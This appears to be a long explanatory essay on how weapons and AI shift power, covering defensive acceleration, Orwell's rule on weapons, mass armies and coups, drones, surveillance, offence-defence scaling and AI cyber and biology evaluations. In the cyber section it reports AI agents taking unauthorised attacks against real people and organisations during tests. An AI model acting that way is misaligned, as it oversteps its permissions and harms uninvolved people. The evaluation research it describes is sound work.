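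History supports Buterin to a degree. Governments paid for Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work, and people got them much sooner than they otherwise would have. Treaties and export controls have kept nuclear weapons out of most countries. Neither example shows that society can speed up a technology's helpful uses without also speeding up its harmful ones, since the biology that helps design a vaccine can also help design a virus. Verdon can also object that whoever decides which technologies to speed up gains power. BitcoinEthereumNews raises the related concern that a rich AI company could buy the votes in blockchain systems that allocate them by token ownership.

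Verdon and Buterin disagree partly about how progress will unfold. Verdon expects steady exponential growth, so he has less reason to steer it. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that in the worst case, whoever first discovers some sudden leap could take over.

Both also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Verdon sells AI hardware, and Buterin wants AI systems to use Ethereum to pay one another and settle disputes.

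### Who pays for defences that protect everyone?

A school that filters its air also protects its pupils' families, who pay nothing towards the filters. Economists call this a public good, and markets usually supply too little of it. The normal solution is to fund it through taxes, but that gives the government a say in which defences people get. Openness makes the problem worse, because a company that gives away its vaccine recipe has less to sell. Buterin admits that the leading projects in most of the fields he discusses are proprietary.

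Buterin has spent years on alternatives. In one of them, quadratic funding, a shared pool tops up a project's donations until the total equals the square of the sum of their square roots. A project gets $10,000 (100²) if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 (10²) if one person gives $100. The formula rewards projects that many people value, but one donor could also trigger the $10,000 payout by giving $1 from each of 100 fake accounts. Buterin acknowledges that the method also favours popular projects over obscure software that everything else relies on.

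In deep funding, his newest idea, jurors judge whether one project contributed more than another to a particular result, and AI models extend their judgments to thousands of other comparisons. This may divide money more wisely, but someone still has to provide it. A fund large enough to pay for filtering the air in a whole country's buildings would probably have to come from a government, or from donors so rich that they would themselves be a concentration of power.

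### Castles protect the lord

Buterin says he doesn't want defence that resembles "the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles were almost purely defensive, but they let lords oppress the surrounding villages without fearing revenge. Robot bodyguards could do the same for a dictator. Freedom depends on whether citizens can defend themselves against their rulers. A technology that makes everyone equally hard to attack may help rulers more, because they already have prisons and police.

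Defensive tools can also make the people they protect dependent on whoever controls them. Elon Musk controls the companies that run both Starlink and Community Notes. In 2022, he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

A government could use Buterin's pocket virus testers to track where people go and whom they meet. He would prevent that with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. A visitor could, for example, prove that she had tested negative without giving her name. But a government could still order guards to turn away anyone who didn't have such a proof.

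### Weapons that nobody can stop

Felix's warning that one undefended weapon is enough for an attacker applies to Buterin's plan too. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, spread evenly over four kinds of weapon, and defenders stop 99% of the attempts that use the first three and none that use the fourth. About 258 attacks succeed. If all the attackers switch to the fourth weapon, all 1,000 succeed despite the other three defences.

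Many attackers can't switch so easily. A skilled hacker, for example, may know nothing about biological viruses. Some defences also cover threats that nobody has foreseen. An air filter works without identifying the virus, so it would slow both pandemics in Felix's example of releasing two at once. It would be much less effective against a disease that spreads by touch, and useless against a nuclear bomb.

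If there is no defence against a weapon, Buterin's reasoning leads to either catastrophe or a protector. He could accept restrictions on that weapon alone, as governments restrict enriched uranium, and keep everything else open. That would be a much smaller concession than Bostrom's Panopticon, but the restrictions might not work for long. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If defenders found no defence in those five years, the government would have to monitor laptops or accept the risk.

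## Who can wield force: soldiers, cheap drones and automated armies

Buterin's castles are an example of an older idea, that the weapons of an age help determine who rules it. The best-known version is George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. He thought the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make, and that the newspapers had neglected it.

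### Orwell's rule

Orwell proposed a general rule, with exceptions, that despotism is likely when the most important weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only while nobody can counter it.

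His main evidence was the musket, which was good enough to win battles and simple enough to make almost anywhere. He credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. The rifles that followed were more complex, but smugglers could carry them to anyone who wanted to fight for independence. He thought every advance after that had favoured the state and the industrial countries, and that the number of countries able to fight a major war had fallen from five in 1939 to three by 1945.

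Orwell expected the atom bomb to continue the trend. He thought two or three super-states would avoid using it on one another and threaten people who couldn't retaliate. If the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, he wrote, it might have brought back barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralised police state. That trade-off still divides people who fear anarchy from people who fear concentrated power.

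As Orwell expected, the nuclear powers have avoided using the bomb on one another. But he thought the outlook for subject peoples was almost hopeless, and most European colonies became independent within three decades. The Vietnamese communists outlasted the United States, which had thousands of nuclear weapons. Three of the first four countries to build the bomb were democracies and remained so.

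Older history doesn't fit the rule neatly either. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay about military technology, points out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of armoured cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy didn't follow. Another commenter cites the trireme, the warship that gave ancient Athens its empire. Triremes were expensive, so by Orwell's rule they should have favoured tyranny. But each one needed a large crew of skilled rowers, mostly from the middle and lower classes, and Athens had to keep those men on its side. The price of a weapon may therefore matter less than the number of willing people needed to use it.

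### Railways, mass armies and the vote

Armies needed the most people between the mid-nineteenth century and the late twentieth. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are the averages for years in which a great power was at war:

| Century | Soldiers | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
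| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues attribute the change mainly to railways. Earlier armies lived largely off the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry food and ammunition to such an army. The researchers compared each country with its own past and found that wartime armies were about two million larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in war, but found no such jump after the French Revolution of 1789. After 1970, when cruise missiles let armies destroy distant targets precisely, the share of the population under arms fell back to roughly its level before 1859.

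Countries that wanted big armies might have built more railways for that reason. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways but, with a few exceptions, didn't lay more track. They have no similar evidence for cruise missiles, and great powers fought few wars after 1970, which could also explain why mass armies declined. The railway results also depend partly on the two world wars. The study is good evidence that railways made mass armies possible and weaker evidence that missiles ended them. It provides no evidence about who ruled the countries with mass armies, which included Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union.

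Other economists have tried to explain how a mass army could change politics. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) argues that conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain, so a ruling elite may choose to share power with them. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), Alesina, Reich and Riboni argue that to make people willing to fight, elites also took less for themselves, provided public services and promoted a national identity. Both theories need testing against history.

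In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) compared how often countries extended the vote to poorer men with and without conscription, in war and in peace. Their data covered countries where some men still couldn't vote, with 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions. Without conscription, the estimated chance of an extension was about 1.5% a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Over a four-year war, those rates would give a 40% chance with conscription and 6% without it.

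Such a pattern could arise because governments offer the vote in exchange for service, or because they fear thousands of trained and armed men. Ingesson and colleagues argue that if fear were the main reason, conscription should also lead to wider democratic reforms, especially just after a war, when the soldiers come home. They found no sign of that. They also found no link between conscription and votes for women, whom states rarely conscripted, which makes a general trend towards modern politics a less likely explanation. The evidence is observational and covers only 47 cases, but it favours the exchange explanation.

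That weakens the forum respondent's claim that firearms gave rise to democracy. Ordinary men seem to have gained the vote mostly because the state needed them as soldiers, and less because they could rebel. By the same reasoning, a citizen who owns a drone has less political leverage than thousands of drone pilots whom the army can't replace.

Mass armies didn't reliably protect democracy once people had it. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscript armies were no less likely to stage coups than professional ones. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. French conscripts helped defeat a revolt against Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s by refusing to obey their officers, but conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. Even soldiers who dislike a coup may obey orders if they don't know that others will refuse.

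### Why coups depend on what soldiers expect

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built his theory of coups around this problem. His book *Seizing Power* covers every military coup attempt he could find from 1950 to 2000, and he interviewed many of the people involved in coups in Ghana. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) describes three models that Singh compares. A coup could be a battle, which the stronger side wins, an election, which the more popular side wins, or a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what everyone else does. Singh prefers the coordination game.

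Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters seize the main radio station to make the army believe that almost everyone already supports them. Suppose an officer would gain as much from joining a successful coup as he would lose from joining a failed one. He should join if he thinks the chance of success is above 50%. If all the officers put it at 40%, nobody joins and the coup fails. If a radio broadcast raises their estimate to 60%, they all join and it succeeds, although the plotters have no more guns than before. If an officer would lose four times as much from a failed coup as he would gain from a successful one, the threshold rises to 80%.

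Singh's critics think he underrates loyalty. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* discusses a coup that Singh uses to support his theory, although the coup collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters. In Turkey in 2016, plotters made the state broadcaster read out their statement, but President Erdoğan asked people to go into the streets in a video call to another channel, and the coup failed. Loyalty and expectations are hard to separate in such cases, because a loyal officer is more likely to act if he expects others to do the same.

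In the 1970s there were around a dozen coup attempts a year, and about half succeeded, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they accept rather than a government's odds of surviving a plot. Capozza also finds that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often, which suggests that coups are not decided the way battles are.

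### When soldiers refuse to shoot

Rulers who survive coups may still need soldiers to put down protests. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a country. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. They argue this is partly because soldiers and police are more willing to abandon a government when its opponents aren't trying to kill them.

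Soldiers can help protesters without joining them. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, count soldiers who ignore an order to attack a crowd as defectors and find that defection greatly improves a nonviolent campaign's chances. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, describe the earlier evidence as "limited and mixed", partly because researchers had lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. Nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common in violent conflicts.

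It is harder to show that nonviolence causes the defection. Organisers may choose peaceful methods because they already know the army is wavering. Stephan and Chenoweth also acknowledge that their data leaves out campaigns that governments crushed at the start, which probably makes peaceful protest look more effective than it is. Still, individual cases clearly show that obedience matters. In Madagascar in October 2025, an elite army unit refused to fire on protesters and joined them, and the president fled. A colonel from the unit then took power, rather than the protesters.

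Rulers depend on soldiers who may one day refuse orders, and their attempts to prevent this can backfire. Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that forces were more likely to defect under rulers who had used a wide range of methods to protect themselves from coups. One such method, setting up rival forces to watch one another, can create resentment. A study in Peace Science Digest found fewer defections where the security forces had more specialised roles, possibly because their members were more satisfied.

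### If machines carried the guns

Robots that obey their chain of command would not join a coup in response to a radio broadcast about which side was winning, or hold their fire because a crowd pleaded with them. A legitimate government with such an army would be safer from rebellious officers. But anyone who controlled the command system, including the head of that government, could use the whole force at once, as in Forethought's coup scenarios.

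People would still design, build, repair and supply the machines, and they could refuse to. The companies that provide the software could also refuse, a power at issue in the dispute over military use of Anthropic's model Claude. But while a soldier facing a crowd knows what he is being told to do, an engineer who updates a targeting system doesn't know that someone will use it on protesters months later. Fewer people could refuse, and most of them would have to decide long before the order came.

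*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that governments with robot soldiers will find it easier to ignore mass protests, and that identifying and killing dissenters will be cheap. The essay compares this to the old imperial practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group, so that they would feel less sympathy for the people they controlled.

One commenter replies that no number of robots can protect mines and power lines from a truly hostile population, unless the robots' owner is willing to kill or drive out everyone living there. On this view, rulers still need people to accept their authority, and protesters can force a government to fight what amounts to an occupation of its own country. The commenter mentions the 2025 protests in Nepal, which brought down the government, although a more recent attempt in Iran failed. A defender of the essay answers that rulers who want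 only resources may not care about legitimacy if robots do the work.

Another reader thought the real disagreement was about that willingness to kill. Human soldiers have carried out many massacres, so their conscience was never a dependable safeguard. But a ruler who orders a massacre today risks a mutiny. Obedient machines would remove that risk, even if other deterrents, such as a ruined economy, stayed the same.

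No army can yet do without soldiers. *Swords and Shields*, by the drone warfare researcher Zachary Kallenborn, gives the example of the Uran-9, an unmanned Russian combat vehicle that struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away and couldn't fire while moving. Kallenborn adds that fog, snow or deliberate tricks can confuse a machine's vision, which may favour defenders because they have more control over the battlefield. AI has improved since, but a ruler would need to trust these machines completely before dismissing soldiers who might refuse his orders.

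### The cheap drone as a new musket

Orwell thought only a way of fighting that didn't depend on huge industrial plants could reverse the trend he described. Small drones look like a candidate. The usual type in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into its target.

In March 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year for around $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. At those rates, each drone that did would cost about $1,400 to $2,900, and even several hits would cost far less than the tank they destroyed. The researchers also estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of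 damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. A Ukrainian member of parliament put the drones' share of casualties on both sides at about 70%. These figures rely heavily on Ukrainian sources, but they consistently indicate that drones had become the main cause of losses at the front.

Cheap drones can also threaten very expensive weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and used them to attack several bomber bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. The operation took a state intelligence service about a year and a half to plan, but a much smaller group could have afforded the drones.

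Armed groups already use cheap drones. Syrian rebels flew their own drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2025, a drone brought down a police helicopter in Colombia, killing at least 12 officers, and officials blamed former FARC guerrillas who had rejected the peace deal. Mexican cartels use drones to drop explosives on rivals, soldiers and villages.

In the first two cases, drones narrowed the gap in power between a state and its armed opponents. The cartel case shows that this doesn't necessarily help ordinary people. Drones widened the gap in power between cartels and villagers, because a local armed group can now attack from the air in ways that only an air force could before.

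### Who can build a million drones?

The numbers from Ukraine also weaken the comparison with the musket. Buying 4.5 million drones a year means buying more than 12,000 a day, which no rebel group can match. Vladimir Putin said that Russia made over 1.5 million drones in 2024. A village blacksmith could repair a musket, but Ukraine and Russia both rely heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics for their drones, and China has restricted exports of some drone parts.

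The United States started later and is paying more. Under its Drone Dominance Program, announced in December 2025, the Defense Department planned to order 30,000 small drones from 12 companies at about $5,000 each. Its last order would be for 150,000 from only five companies at about $2,300 each.

States are also finding ways to counter drones, and Orwell thought a simple weapon loses its value to the weak once it can be countered. They jam radio signals, hang nets over roads and use cheap drones to ram other drones. These countermeasures rarely work for long. Russia and Ukraine, for example, have both responded to jamming with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. But governments at least have the money and legal authority to keep looking for new countermeasures. In the United States, private citizens cannot legally jam radio signals.

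Myanmar shows how a state can catch up with rebels who adopt drones first. Rebels there used commercial drones to help capture many army bases in late 2023. They lost that advantage once the army bought large numbers of drones and jammers, and by 2025 the army had retaken several towns. Chinese pressure on some rebel groups also helped the army, so drones don't explain the whole reversal.

Autonomy would make the size of an arsenal matter more. At present, almost every FPV drone needs a trained pilot, which limits how many drones a side can fly at once. Suppose rebels have 1,000 drones and 100 pilots, while the army has 100,000 drones and 1,000 pilots. If each pilot flies one drone at a time, the army can launch ten times as many drones at once as the rebels. If the drones fly themselves, both sides can launch more, but the army can launch 100 times as many as the rebels.

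A commenter on the *Rifleman* essay argues that if the most important fighter is a young engineer with a drone, countries will have to inspire a large class of skilled people to fight. If it is an executive with a multibillion-dollar AI model, they will need to please a few hundred people at most. Zoë Marriage, a professor of security at SOAS in London, argues in *AI warfare and power* that a hierarchy is already in place, in which people and companies in rich countries own the technology and armies test it on people in poorer ones.

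Cheap drones have probably narrowed the gap in military power between states and organised armed groups, and between small armies and large ones, but much of this change is likely to be temporary. In wars decided by numbers, the side with more factories should regain its advantage, and sooner if drones no longer need pilots. Drones will probably go on helping terrorists and assassins after they have stopped helping rebels to hold territory, because a single surprise attack doesn't depend on outnumbering the enemy. They have so far done little for unarmed citizens facing their own government, and self-flying police drones would leave those citizens worse off.

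### Cameras that make force unnecessary

A government that can identify protest organisers early may never have to ask its soldiers to shoot. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best-known study of AI's role in this. They combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. In the quarter after an episode, local governments bought noticeably more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

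The researchers used the weather to test whether the technology worked. They couldn't simply compare places with and without it, because the places that bought it were the ones with unrest. Weather affects how likely people are to protest, and the police can't control it. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favored protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest, although the researchers say they couldn't measure the effect directly. Areas that bought more cameras may also have hired more police or made more arrests.

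Companies that won government contracts for facial recognition also gained, producing about 49% more software in the next two years than before, including products for private customers. Repression and innovation therefore reinforced each other, contrary to the hope that autocracies would fall behind in AI because they stifle creativity.

The data ends in 2020, before AI models could read and summarise large amounts of text. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities despite the cameras. The police then used phone data and facial recognition to track down participants, so the technology seems to have been more useful for punishing protesters than for preventing protests. UN investigators reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities were using drones and facial recognition to find women who broke the compulsory hijab rules.

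Newer AI could help make sense of what cameras and phones collect, the part of surveillance that used to need the most staff. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of the movements of Uyghurs and other people the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI's report is evidence that officials want such systems. *AI-tocracy* measured whether facial recognition reduces unrest, but nobody has yet done the same for these newer tools.

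## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in cyberspace and biology

Felix and cousin_it disagree about whether defences can keep up with new weapons. Researchers study such questions using the offence-defence balance, the ratio of what an attacker must spend to succeed to what a defender must spend to stop the attack. If it takes $3 million to beat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

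Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between offense and defense can change when both sides spend more, so it isn't a fixed property of a weapon. In their example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

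### Finding flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and the people responsible for fixing them don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them at random, and defenders separately find *D* and fix them all. Defenders miss a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so the number that attackers can expect to use is

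*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

For a program with 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Share that defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly help attackers. Once defenders find more than half of the flaws, further improvements help defenders more than attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. AI that improves everyone's tools would move both sides down the table, and attackers would benefit first.

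The real situation could be better or worse for defenders than the table suggests. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, attackers will know of fewer that defenders have missed. But the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws to the program and that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only 80% of those flaws, attackers have 9.2 usable flaws instead of 9 in the first row, and 20 instead of none in the last. Slow repairs therefore do the most damage when flaws are easy to find.

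More spending by both sides doesn't always favour defence in the end. Suppose attackers fire missiles at a ship, which fires one interceptor at each missile, with a 50% chance of stopping it. On average, five missiles out of 10 get through, or 500 out of 1,000. Defenders would gain from larger numbers only if they could fill the air so densely with interceptors that nothing got past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

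### When easier attack is better for states

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), disputes most scholars' assumption that states are worse off when attack is easier. In its model, two identical states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner takes everything and no longer needs an army.

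If defence is easy, two states can deter each other with small, cheap armies. As attack becomes easier, they need larger armies to keep the peace, which makes both poorer. Eventually deterrence fails and they fight. Wars are most expensive when neither attackers nor defenders have an advantage, because extra weapons then make the most difference to who wins. If attackers have a very large advantage, wars are short and both sides spend less on them. States are therefore best off when defence is easy, worst off in between, and somewhat better off again when attack is very easy.

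Invented numbers show how war could be better than peace in this model. Each of two states has resources worth 1 a year, and they split equally a disputed territory worth 0.2. If each spends 0.05 on arms, it keeps 1.05 a year (1 − 0.05 + 0.1). If each has to spend 0.6, it keeps only 0.5. If a quick war eliminates one state and leaves the other with 2 a year after the war's costs, the average is 1, twice as much as in peace with the higher arms spending.

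Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, where a century of war between rival lords ended when the Tokugawa shoguns finished unifying the country and began their long military rule. The model measures what states have to spend and leaves out how a victorious state treats its people, so it can count a permanent tyranny as an improvement. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, because leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to win quickly. They think states would do better to unite by agreement.

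In the model, easy attack is good for states only because one of them wins and has no rivals left. That reasoning doesn't apply to small groups, because a government that defeats one terrorist cell still has to worry about the next. Terrorists also don't need to hold territory, and killing people in a city takes far fewer resources than occupying it. A weapon could therefore leave the balance between two armies unchanged while making a small group much more dangerous. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including how likely attacks are and how much damage they do. It suggests that helping defenders is more useful than deciding which side is ahead.

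### Does the balance ever change much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between attackers and defenders rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. The share of the world's population that dies in war has varied enormously since 1400 but shows no clear long-run trend, even though soldiers went from using swords to air strikes. He thinks that if aircraft and computers didn't upset the balance, we need strong evidence to believe that AI will.

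One explanation is that defenders adapt. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which made it much easier to shoot a US president. The Secret Service could change how it protected presidents in response, so a forecast based only on the rifles would have predicted too many assassinations.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies to Tabarrok. Its main concern is AI that turns against humanity, but three of its objections also apply to human attackers:

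- **Deaths don't measure the balance.** The First World War favoured defenders, and it killed millions partly because neither side could break through.
- **A temporary advantage can be enough.** People whose country is conquered or destroyed don't benefit when the balance later recovers.
- **The worst wars have become deadlier.** Before 1600, no conflict killed more than 100 in every 100,000 of the world's people. Several have done so in each century since.

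A commenter disputes the last point. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the global death rate, because it involved only one small country, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. Wars may therefore have become larger without becoming more destructive for the countries that fight them.

Tabarrok is probably right that people who predict disaster tend to forget how well defenders adapt. But adaptation takes time and often follows a successful attack. The Secret Service stopped driving presidents through cities in open cars only after a gunman with a rifle killed John F. Kennedy in 1963. A country can survive the loss of a president and learn from it, but a pathogen that kills billions from one release would leave no time to adapt. Adaptation can also widen the gap between rulers and everyone else, because presidents get armoured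 cars and most people don't. The record of past wars mainly covers states and armies, so it can't show what small groups would do with weapons they have never had.

### How well AI can hack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has published some of the best measurements of AI's hacking ability. Its shorter tests require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small computer system, while its longer ones require taking over a simulated company network.

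AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, found that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level tests. No model could complete any of those tests before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to take over a network in a 32-step simulation that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also took over a second network, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on the short tests, so the ability was not unique to one company.

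AISI also estimates the length of the longest tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The latest figures are very uncertain, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the best models completed nearly all of them. AISI also limited how much computation the models could use, so its estimates understate what they can do.

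A bigger limitation is that the simulated networks had no defenders. AISI gave the models a way in and didn't penalize them for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The tests show that AI can take over small, poorly protected networks without human help, but AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended ones. The results are therefore evidence about AI's ability to attack, but they don't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

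AI agents may also attack without anyone asking them to. AISI disclosed that during one of its cyber tests, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Threats of punishment already do little to stop determined terrorists, and they cannot deter an attack that no person chose to make.

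### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Defenders can use the same abilities. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' AI systems searched software for flaws on their own for about 143 hours. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and produced 43 working fixes, according to IBM's *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved*. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the widely used database software SQLite that hackers were preparing to exploit. TechRepublic's *AI Beats Hackers to a Zero-Day Cybersecurity Discovery, Twice* quotes a Google executive who believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack.

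The numbers have since become much larger. The security company Palo Alto Networks said in August 2026 that its AI had found 14,090 flaws in open-source software in two months, almost all of them previously unreported (Network World's *Palo Alto Networks at Black Hat*). The company sells protection against such flaws, so it has a reason to publicise them. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the result depends on the share of all flaws that defenders have found, which is unknown because nobody knows how many remain.

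Google's data gives a better idea of what attackers are doing. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), organisations disclosed 5,045 software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in those eight months. But it counted 141 flaws in use over that period, about 18 a month, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, about 11 a month. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, and flaws defenders already knew about rose from roughly 3 a month to 7.

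Google's researchers suspect that AI is helping attackers to exploit known flaws before everyone has installed the fixes. In November 2026 they described an AI system that exploited such flaws without a person approving each attack (Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*). Network World reports that organisations used to have about 55 days to install a fix before attacks became widespread. This year, attackers exploited one flaw that a defenders' AI agent had found within four days of its disclosure.

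Finding a flaw before attackers do isn't always enough to protect systems. In August 2026, a team of defenders using AI found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs tens of millions of web applications. A second team found it independently days later, according to the newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions*. News of the flaw broke in October, before a fix was ready. Governments advised organisations to take affected systems offline, but the details leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due, according to *Is the internet still safe?* in the Hindustan Times. The case illustrates both sides of the scaling model. Two teams found the same flaw, as we would expect if AI tools tend to make the same discoveries, but finding it didn't protect systems until the fix was installed.

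Repairs also depend on people who may have little time or money. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that a start-up spent about $1,000 on AI to find 21 flaws in the video software FFmpeg. Volunteers who maintain such software then have to check and fix what the AI finds. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the defensive part of the scaling model only helps companies that invest in defence. A large bank can pay for constant AI testing and rapid updates, but a small hospital may struggle to install last month's fixes. AI could therefore make the richest organisations safer while leaving others easier to attack, even if organisations became more secure on average.

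### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

In biology, the most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

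Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants tried to complete five laboratory tasks without a teacher. The tasks used harmless materials, but together they represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

On the main test, completing all three core tasks, four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced people's chances by a quarter or more than doubled them.

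The trial couldn't settle the question because so few people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They calculated that, with success this rare, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from AI. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect on typical beginners, but a smaller effect could still exist and be large enough to matter.

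Even a modest effect could matter if enough people try. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1% chance of success. We should expect 10 successes without AI, and 14 if AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed. AI could also persuade more people that the attempt is worth making. The trial couldn't measure that because it paid everyone to take part.

The results also don't measure how dangerous today's models are. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. For example, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and newer specialised tools make fewer such mistakes. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into a single project, none of which the trial required.

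AISI's findings look more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. AISI also found in internal studies that beginners could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI. These findings differ from the trial's partly because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. AISI also says that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but that knowledge alone can't replace an experienced researcher's help in the laboratory.

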